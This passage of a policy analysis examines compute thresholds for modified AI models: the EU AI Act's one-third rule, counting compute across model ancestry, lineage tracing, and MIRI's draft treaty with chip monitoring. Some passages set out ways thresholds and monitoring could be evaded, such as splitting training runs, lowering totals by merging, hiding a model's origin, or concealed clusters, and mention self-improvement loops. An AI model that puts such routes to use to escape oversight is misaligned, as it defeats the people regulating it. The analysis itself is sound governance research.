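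A fixed compute threshold doesn't reflect how much a model has changed. With a threshold of 3×10^24 FLOP, a developer could retrain the small model with 30 times its original compute, effectively building a new one, before any duties applied. The draft avoided this by using that threshold only for models with systemic risk, but its lower threshold of 3×10^21 FLOP could be reached by minor changes to large models. Training the 70B model with that much compute covers about 7 billion tokens and costs roughly $2,100, so a company adapting it to legal or medical text could become a provider after using 0.05% of the model's original training compute.

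The final rule scales with the original model's training compute, so it allows the largest changes to the strongest models. Somebody could modify a 10^26 FLOP model with up to 3.3×10^25 FLOP and have no duties as a provider. A company that used a third of that compute to train a new model would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the concern is what the finished model can do, the rule should allow less modification of frontier models than of weak ones, because frontier models need less additional training to become dangerous.

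The Commission defends a relative limit as fair to modifiers of both large and small models. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a model with more parameters, so a fixed FLOP limit would let the modifier of a small model use far more data than the modifier of a large one. A limit that grows with the number of parameters corrects for this difference.

But the one-third threshold also rises with the amount of data used to train the original model, which the fairness argument doesn't justify. In the Commission's list of examples, one model has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion. A third of the original compute is enough to train the first on 12 trillion new tokens, but the second on only 6 trillion. A threshold set at a fixed number of new tokens, converted into FLOP for each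 model's size, would fit the Commission's reasoning better.

A better defence of the relative limit is Mowshowitz's argument for California's 25% rule, that responsibility should lie with whoever did the work. The share of compute is a reasonable measure of who did the work, even if it is a poor measure of how the model's behaviour changed. An absolute limit has a practical advantage, since a modifier can check it without knowing how the original model was trained.

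The Commission dropped the 3×10^21 figure in two steps. It first raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, a third of which is 3.3×10^22. The draft had relied on examples that included research models trained by universities and non-profit groups, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It then made the limit relative to the original model's training compute, for equal treatment, and kept the fixed figure only for modifiers who can't estimate that compute.

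The abandoned limit is the only compute limit for modifications discussed so far that a small self-improvement loop could plausibly have reached. If the generated attempts count, one round of the 70B loop uses 1.44×10^21 FLOP, so the loop would have crossed the limit in its third round. SEAL, at no more than 8.6×10^19 FLOP, would have been far below it. A limit that low would also have covered many harmless projects, so it would be hard to justify imposing more than a duty to report on those who crossed it.

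Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or worsens a risk. They accept that FLOP is a crude measure but think the alternatives are crude too. Their combined test can at least account for a modification that uses little compute but has serious effects, which neither a relative nor an absolute compute threshold can do alone.

### No revision so far, and the start of enforcement

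The Commission expected the one-third rule to have little immediate effect. Its guidelines state that "currently few modifications may meet the criterion" and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. The draft guidelines went further and assumed that no modification at the time significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission is probably right that few modifications meet the criterion. The largest ordinary fine-tune that Heim and Koessler knew of used 14% of the original compute, and the original developer, to whom the rule doesn't apply, usually carries out the biggest post-training runs. The draft's assumption is much harder to justify, because a small amount of training can remove refusals that a model has learned.

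By late 2026 the rule appeared to be unchanged. In April the Commission's answers to companies still gave the one-third limit and both fallback values. The EU amended the AI Act in July, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute thresholds for models. Mayer Brown dates the model guidelines to 2026, but the contents it describes match those of July 2025, so the date is probably a mistake. Calls for revision have focused on the 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

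The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and, when those fall short, to use its formal powers.

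The Commission's AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether any recipient had become a provider by modifying someone else's model. Few companies are likely to have become providers under the one-third rule, and those below the limit have no duty as providers to tell the AI Office what they changed.

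## Tracing a model's ancestry so that its compute can be added up

A company that modifies somebody else's model can stay under the EU's one-third limit even if several other companies have already modified it. A cumulative count would close that gap by adding up the compute from every step since the first training run. A regulator would need to know which models the final one came from and how much compute each step used. It would also need rules for models with two parents, models that learned from another model's outputs, and training data that an AI system wrote. California's SB 53 already relies on a cumulative total but contains no rules for most of these cases.

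### Which computation counts

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed rules for counting training compute. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't bind the Commission. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the earlier defence of compute thresholds, is one of its four authors.

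Their scheme includes computation by default if it contributes directly to the weights of the final model. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
- Does it create training material that depends on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts.

Counting the compute used to produce training data can greatly increase a model's total. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on moves chosen by its own search. The search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11, so producing the examples took more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because the examples reflected the network's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

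The same reasoning covers a language model that trains on its own graded attempts. But the scheme also excludes outputs that are never used in training, so a developer could argue that discarded attempts don't count. In the running example, 99% of what the 70B model writes is discarded.

Erben and colleagues also exclude data preparation, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that only generate data. They exclude text written by another model if developers could reuse it elsewhere, because they consider it similar to a dataset written by people. This conflicts with the AI Act's introductory recitals, which list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's guidelines later followed the recitals and counted private synthetic data towards the 10^25 threshold.

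To limit paperwork, developers would not have to track operations in detail if those operations together used less than 20% of the total compute, unless the authority asked. For the 70B example, that allowance is about 1.6×10^24 FLOP, enough for 37,500 of the small fine-tuning rounds. Any of the low-compute self-improvement loops described earlier could run hundreds of times within it.

The study gives an example of a low-compute step that falls within the allowance. AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, using about 5×10^20 FLOP, while the original training took about 4×10^25. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such steps can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for risk, so they would let the authority demand the figures, but only if it had some reason to suspect a model.

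### Measuring the same training run twice

Developers would report two estimates of their training compute. One uses the familiar rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The other uses the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × rated speed × training time × share of rated speed achieved

Suppose the developer of the 70B example ran 8,000 H100 chips for 32 days at 40% of their rated speed. The hardware estimate is 8.8×10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 times the 6.3×10^24 from the parameter rule. Erben and colleagues found the same average gap in 23 pairs of estimates.

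The study proposes taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which gives 7.5×10^24. An annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which gives 7.4×10^24, so the inconsistency hardly matters unless the two estimates are far apart. The hardware method counts every operation the chips performed, but it can't separate out the operations that a rule excludes. The parameter method can separate them if the developer documents each stage of training.

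The two estimates for the 70B model differ by about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, as much compute as 60,000 fine-tuning rounds. Uncertainty about the original model's compute is therefore much larger than what a low-compute modification adds.

### Lower thresholds for models that reuse others

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the threshold according to how the developer made the model, because a raw compute total understates the abilities of a model that acquired them from another model.

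They would count fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15% of the original compute, in one step or in total. To get this figure, they looked for the smallest improvement in prediction error that they could confidently distinguish from chance, which was about 2%. A scaling law then gives the compute needed:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%. For the 70B example, the limit is 9.45×10^23 FLOP, or 22,500 fine-tuning rounds. This calculation applies to additional general training, but targeted fine-tuning can change a particular ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also had a practical reason to ignore small modifications, because the model-sharing platform Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

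For distillation and similar methods, they offer two solutions. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could set the threshold for such models ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The savings they cite range from 60% in one experiment to a factor of 50 in another, so any single discount is somewhat arbitrary.

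They propose a smaller discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parts to an existing model and trains the larger result. Expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, so the EU threshold would fall to between 2×10^24 and 5×10^24.

The original training of the 70B model in the example already exceeds the lowered threshold of 10^24. Unless the rule required a minimum amount of distillation, training the model on a few pages of another model's output could be enough to make it regulated.

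### One family tree, three totals

Suppose one company trains the 70B model in the example on another trillion tokens, all of them code, and a second company trains the original on 500 billion tokens of medical text. Someone then merges the two versions by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The merged model generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a new 7B student model on them.

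The table shows three ways to add up the compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP. For the student, the table assumes that the law counts both the teacher's total compute and the compute the teacher used to write text for the student.

| Model | Compute added | Shared training counted once | Parents' totals added | Parents' totals averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 70B model | 6.30 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
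| Programming version | 0.42 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| Medical version | 0.21 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| Merged model | Almost none | 6.93 | 13.23 | 6.62 |
| Student | 0.18 | 7.11 | 13.41 | 6.80 |

Adding the parents' totals puts the merged model above the EU threshold of 10^25 only because it counts the original training twice. The error doubles with every generation of merging. After four generations, descendants of the 70B model would have an official total above California's threshold of 10^26, even if nobody had done substantial training since the original run.

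Averaging the totals creates the opposite problem, because it gives the merged model a lower total than the programming version, as if merging had undone some of the training. A developer whose model had reached 1.05×10^25 FLOP could merge it with an earlier version at 9×10^24, and the official total would fall to 9.75×10^24.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting shared training once and adding whatever is unique to each parent:

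total = sum of the compute of every distinct training step in the model's ancestry

For this to work, every training step needs an identifier so that a regulator can recognise the same step when it appears on two branches. The compute total may still overstate what the merged model can do, because merging usually improves a model by less than the added compute would suggest.

Erben and colleagues use another rule when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. They give the new model the total of its largest parent, so combining ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would produce one with a total of 10^25, not 10^26. They accept that developers could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if that happens. The choice between the two rules changes the total by only 3% in the family tree above, but tenfold with ten unrelated parents.

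The student's total also depends on how it learns from the teacher. If the developer saves the teacher's text and trains the student on it, the scheme counts only the student's own training, 4.2×10^22 FLOP. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, the scheme also counts the compute used to produce them, and the total is more than four times as high, at 1.82×10^23 FLOP. The two methods can produce similar students. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher.

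Pistillo and Villalobos's rules would leave this family below the EU threshold. The two fine-tunes add 6.7% and 3.3% of the original compute, or 10% together in the merged model, so neither counts. The student's teacher is below 10^25, and the student is below the reduced threshold of 10^24.

### Model families on Hugging Face

Real model families can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 recorded links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. Many families had many branches but relatively few generations, though some chains reached nearly 40 generations. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations.

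Merges were much rarer than fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues expect that merging could join nearly all the models into one network if it becomes more popular. Avoiding double-counting of shared training would then require checking for overlaps across most of the platform. The platform is also growing quickly. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.94 million public models, over a million more than Laufer and colleagues had found the year before.

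Parent records are incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had logged, and about a third of the models had no documentation page. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, including both models that users had liked and those models' recorded ancestors. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset.

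*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no documentation page or one with no useful information about their origins. It estimated that fewer than half of the remaining pages named the model's immediate parent. Many named only the original model at the top of the family.

A record that names only the original model causes a fairly small error in the compute total, because the original training accounts for most of the compute. In the family tree above, skipping both fine-tunes would put the merged model at 6.30×10^24 FLOP instead of 6.93×10^24, an error of 9%. If the record omitted the original too, it would miss almost all of the compute.

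Some of the listed parent names are also unusable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that developers often fill in the parent field by hand, or that software fills it with a location that matches no public model. Merged models, at least, often list several parents.

Existing legal duties to pass on information have not produced good records. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a modified model to include a copy of the agreement, yet Laufer and colleagues found that developers of descendant models often switched to licences with no such condition. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with complete licence notices kept those notices. A duty to pass on compute figures would probably work no better without checks.

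### Identifying a missing parent

When records are missing, researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so close relatives have similar weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) compared models' weights and recovered every link in 25 small family trees. The comparison didn't show which of two linked models was the parent, but an investigator who knows which model came first can work that out.

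Ogawa and colleagues mainly wanted a method for models whose weights are private. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the fine-tuning examples, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. If one model does better than another on examples from a single task and about equally well on the rest, the first is probably the second's child. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, scores every possible pair this way and picks the family tree with the highest total score. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

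| Method | Correct parents, using the training examples | Correct parents, using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Assume every model is a child of the original | 31.7% | 31.7% |

An investigator often won't have the training examples, so the lower figures are more realistic. Without them, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents in trees of models derived from an 8-billion-parameter model, while random guessing would find 17%. The test conditions were also unusually favourable. Each tree had seven or nine models, Ogawa and colleagues knew the original model and the possible training tasks, and there were no merges or missing generations.

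Errors accumulate along a chain of ancestors. If a method identifies each parent correctly 74% of the time and its errors are independent, it traces a model's ancestry back three generations correctly only 41% of the time.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of a model's ancestry that looks for traces left by the order of the original model's training data. Later training weakens those traces, so a heavily retrained descendant should be harder to identify. *Stemma* (2026) warns that signals in particular outputs can also shift when an operator changes the prompts or deployment settings. A developer could deliberately retrain a model or change its prompts and settings to hide its origin.

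Tests on merged models have had mixed results. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a merged model with its three parents and found similarity scores well above 0.5 for each, out of a maximum of 1. This is encouraging, but it covers only one merge. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) studied a set of image models that included five merges and found that the similarity of their outputs matched the true family tree only moderately (rank correlation 0.46).

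Most methods also look for only one source. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reporting a set of related models at a chosen level of confidence. This helps investigators avoid missing a relative, but it makes compute harder to add up because each possible family tree gives a different total. Even a perfect ancestry test would identify the parent without showing how much compute the developer used to make the child.

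### Who would keep the register

Hugging Face is an obvious candidate to run a register of model ancestry because it already hosts many of the models and has a field for naming the base model. It could make the field compulsory, ask for compute figures, and compare the weights of new uploads with those of known models. It receives roughly a million new models a year, or more than 2,500 a day, so nearly all the checking would have to be automatic. The register would also miss models that developers publish elsewhere.

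A public body such as the EU's AI Office could require records from everyone in its jurisdiction and penalise false ones. It would probably have to restrict the register to descendants of large models, or to modifications above a minimum size. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% limit would make the workload manageable, but an aggregate limit works only if somebody has recorded the smaller modifications that count towards it.

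Developers could make their records harder to falsify. Erfan and colleagues describe two systems for doing this. AIBoMGen creates a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model during training, and Atlas uses secure hardware and a log that exposes later changes. Both give honest developers a way to prove what they did, but neither provides information about training runs in which the developer chose not to use it.

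A register would contain little or nothing about private modifications. Suppose an agent fine-tunes the 70B model 100 times on a private server and its owner publishes only the last version. The register would list that version as a child of the 70B model and omit the other 99. If the owner published nothing, the register would list none of them. Even a complete record would barely change the compute total, because the 100 rounds use 4.2×10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of the original compute.

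Even an honestly kept register of models would omit scaffold changes, because they don't change the weights. A direct edit to the weights would appear as a new model with almost no added compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is more likely to expose a successful self-improvement loop than any check of the models' ancestry.

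### When every descendant inherits a total above the threshold

A complete register would create a different problem, because a version of a model that writes product descriptions and a version that finds security flaws could have practically the same total compute. Erben and colleagues put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so every descendant that inherits this figure is above the EU threshold. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens adds only about 2.4×10^20 FLOP, or 0.0006%.

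In the 70B family, by contrast, nearly all the descendants are below the threshold. In both families, the total mostly reflects which original model was used, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what later developers did to that model.

One option is to count only the compute added since the last version that an accountable developer tested. A light fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B would then count as 2.4×10^20 FLOP, and a version retrained on a trillion tokens would count as 2.4×10^24 FLOP, 10,000 times as much. Leaving out the original training also removes the largest source of double counting in merges. The EU's one-third rule and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule work partly this way, since both compare the added compute with the original model's training compute.

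Added compute alone doesn't reflect how capable the model was to begin with. Using 10^22 FLOP to train a frontier model on hacking tasks is more worrying than using it to train a weak model on them. A regulator could therefore track both the inherited total, to judge the starting point, and the added compute, to judge the size of the change. A law might then require a short test report from anyone who makes more than a modest change to a model above the threshold.

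Keeping both figures would distinguish heavy retraining from light fine-tuning, but not a harmless $30 fine-tune from a harmful one, because the two fine-tunes would start from the same total and add the same 4.2×10^19 FLOP.

A register of each model's parents could be useful even if nobody added up the compute. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that malicious prompts designed for an original model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. When someone discovers that a model is vulnerable to such a prompt, a regulator could use the register to find the models most likely to share the weakness and warn the people who run them.

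## A draft treaty with its own limit on post-training compute

A fixed limit on each modification avoids having to add up compute along a model's ancestry, which takes records that mostly don't exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit, 10^23 FLOP, in a draft treaty written at MIRI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that need more study.

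*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only the MIRI draft sets a compute limit for post-training. Three others would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and one of those, *A Narrow Path*, would also require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little compute they use. The other four deal with verification and do not specify limits.

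### What the limits cover

The limits apply to each training run separately.

| Compute in one run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

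To get approval, a developer must show the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the run may use only methods on an official whitelist. The technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

The draft treaty defines training as any process that optimises a model's weights through learning or search, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Post-training covers any training run after pre-training, as well as all training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. Nobody could therefore avoid the lower limit by calling a large modification of an existing model a second pre-training run.

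By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had public weights. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using those models, but think it feasible to prevent large modifications. The 70B example used six times as much compute as the treaty would allow for a new model, but anyone could keep running it and fine-tune it within the post-training limit.

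MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are so far below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that nobody could build one with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the treaty. It also says that researchers understand the effects of post-training and inference less well than those of pre-training, and it offers no calculation for the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

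### Six months on 16 chips

An H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, so reaching the post-training limit takes:

10^23 / (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^8 chip-seconds, or about 69,000 chip-hours

That much compute would take six months on 16 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unregistered. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and better use of the chips, which would cut the time to about 73 days. At the optimistic chip price used earlier, the computation would cost $70,000.

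For the 70B example, the limit allows 238 billion tokens of further training, or about 2,400 small fine-tuning rounds. A developer running one round a day would reach the limit in six and a half years, compared with 137 years under the EU's one-third rule.

Because the limit is a fixed amount of compute, it is tightest for the largest models, which is the reverse of the EU's rule. It equals 1.6% of the 70B example's original training compute, but only 0.26% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

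### Which modifications would reach the limits

Most of the modifications described so far use far too little compute to need approval.

| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold rewriting, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | No training | Outside the limits |
| An agent's small repair to the 70B model | 1.3×10^18 | No approval needed |
| One fine-tuning round on the 70B model | 4.2×10^19 | No approval needed |
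| Two rounds of SEAL, including discarded trials | At most 8.6×10^19 | No approval needed |
| One round on the 70B model, including the attempts it generates | 1.44×10^21 | No approval needed |
| Distilling 10 billion tokens into the 70B model | 4.2×10^21 | No approval needed |
| Training the 70B model on another trillion tokens of code | 4.2×10^23 | Banned |

Direct edits to a model's weights might count as training, because the definition includes search methods, but they take almost no arithmetic.

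The draft has no clause that adds successive runs together, but its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", so the coalition could treat an automated loop as one continuous run. If the coalition also counted the compute used to generate the model's attempts, a loop on the 70B model would need approval in its seventh round and exceed the limit in its seventieth. If the coalition treated every round as a new run, the loop could continue indefinitely. Alibaba's 33 rounds of automated retraining could then have used up to 3.3×10^24 FLOP in total, more than three times the limit for a new model. Several developers who modified a model in turn would have an even stronger case for counting their runs separately.

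A definition of when one run ends and another begins would settle much of this. The draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute limits, which might discourage developers from deliberately splitting runs. That restriction would not affect people who build on one another's published models without intending to evade the limits.

### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues also want to stop research that would make a given amount of compute more productive. One article of the treaty would restrict new training methods that significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute those models need. The commentary on that article extends the restriction to better algorithms for inference.

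A self-improvement loop that doesn't train a model could therefore still break the treaty. If an agent rewrote its scaffold and found a much better way to search for solutions, the result might count as a prohibited advance in inference. Fixing a file-editing tool, which accounted for some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement, probably wouldn't count. The draft leaves such decisions to a research division of the coalition, and a developer would have trouble predicting them.

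Enforcement would depend on watching people. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. But Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and any of them could run an agent that experiments with its own code and might not know what it had discovered.

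Scher and colleagues recognise that their framework depends on governments acting before AI can do much of the work of AI development. After that, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have this ability. Alibaba's automated retraining suggests that this part of the draft is already out of date.

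### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by a fast network, or work together on a task. Two standard eight-chip servers would be exempt, but if a third were added in the same building, all three would have to be registered. The register would list the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, along with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it every 90 days.

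Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Governments would look for undeclared clusters by examining sales records and electricity use, interviewing technicians and studying satellite images. The treaty text allows 120 days for all of this. An appendix allows a more realistic two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

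At registered sites, inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of the operators' declared work. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. A country could also request an inspection of a suspected secret site. The United States and China would both have to approve the request, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Once a request was approved, inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours.

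Inspectors must also distinguish training from inference. Large training runs send far more data between chips than inference does, so slow network cables can prevent these runs without stopping ordinary AI services. They wouldn't prevent a small modification like SEAL's, which used two chips that can sit in the same server.

Another method is to recognise training from measurements of how a chip behaves, without reading the data on it. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a classifier of this kind by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari. Ansari notes that H100 chips already have counters that record their operations, but the manufacturer designed them for debugging and people can access them through the chip's firmware. He also found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing as AI training. He thinks the hardware checks that a treaty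 needs most are the least developed.

### What is feasible to detect

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring known sites and tracking newly made chips is feasible, even under a low compute limit. Officials can cut the power to a known site as a last resort. New chips are easy to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and their key parts. Finding existing, undeclared clusters is much harder.

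The table gives their description of what an outside observer would see, and the time each cluster would need to reach 10^23 FLOP at 4×10^14 operations per second per chip.

| Hidden cluster (H100 chips) | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 3 days |
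| 100 | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 29 days |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 6 months |

Detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 chips, more than 600 times the registration limit. That figure comes from one study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it applies only to clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

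Many AI chips already have unknown owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, even though that would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber existing ones. They say the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. They suggest that governments buy existing chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. They would also consider lowering the registration limit to eight chips. MIRI concedes, however, that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

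Somebody could also spread a large training run across many unregistered clusters, a threat that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends countering it with chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of a cluster. A person modifying the 70B model doesn't need to split the work, because one eight-chip server can complete a fine-tuning round in less than four hours and would be exempt even under the lower registration limit.

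### The burden on academic research

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. A lab that bought one more server would have to register and perhaps give up physical control of its machines. Any experiment above 10^22 FLOP would need inspectors from two governments, although an experiment of about that size might cost only $7,000 and take 18 days on 16 chips.

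The research restrictions would probably harm universities more than the compute limits would. SEAL and *Absolute Zero* used small models, but both studies looked for better ways to train general-purpose systems. Research like this could become illegal even if every experiment used far less than 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it here because more efficient methods would undo any limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. If this trend continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them too. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

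This reply is stronger if MIRI's later estimate is right that the compute needed for a given result falls sixtyfold each year. After two years at the threefold rate, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 9×10^22 today. At the sixtyfold rate, it would achieve what takes 3.6×10^25 today, which is nearly the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At that pace, compute limits would not stay effective for long without some control on research. But a research ban would also have to stop researchers who need only a few chips, and the draft provides no reliable way to find them.

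### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to restrain countries that don't sign it. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would face export bans and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence.

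The draft presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an unauthorised $70,000 post-training run could help justify an attack. An attack over one such run is unlikely, because the draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate and its governing council would review each case. The presumption still seems far too broad for modifications of existing models, which companies make for many ordinary reasons.

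Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would be willing to use force with or without a treaty. They add that stating the conditions for using force openly makes deterrence clearer and abuse easier to challenge. They concede that political support does not yet exist. MIRI replies that support for a policy can appear suddenly after a crisis, and proposes smaller first steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

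The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft treaty's own precedent, shows how hard it is to get every country to comply. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large facilities that other countries can watch for, but someone outside the AI treaty would need only a copy of the weights and a server to improve the 70B model.

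## Rules for agent systems and improvement loops

The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty apply to training, so they don't cover an agent that improves only its scaffold. The thresholds already in force don't cover it either. A law could regulate the whole agent rather than the model inside it, as the EU already does for some uses of AI. Other proposals would put duties on anyone who modifies a model, or on anyone who runs a self-improvement loop.

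### Models and systems in EU law

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The model is the trained network. The system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, with its prompts, tools and interface. If the Darwin Gödel Machine ran on the 70B example, its rewriting would change the system but not the model.

Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on what a system is used for, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a system is high-risk if it is part of certain safety-regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on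 matters such as accuracy and human oversight. These rules start to apply in late 2027 or 2028.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider, even if another company built the system.

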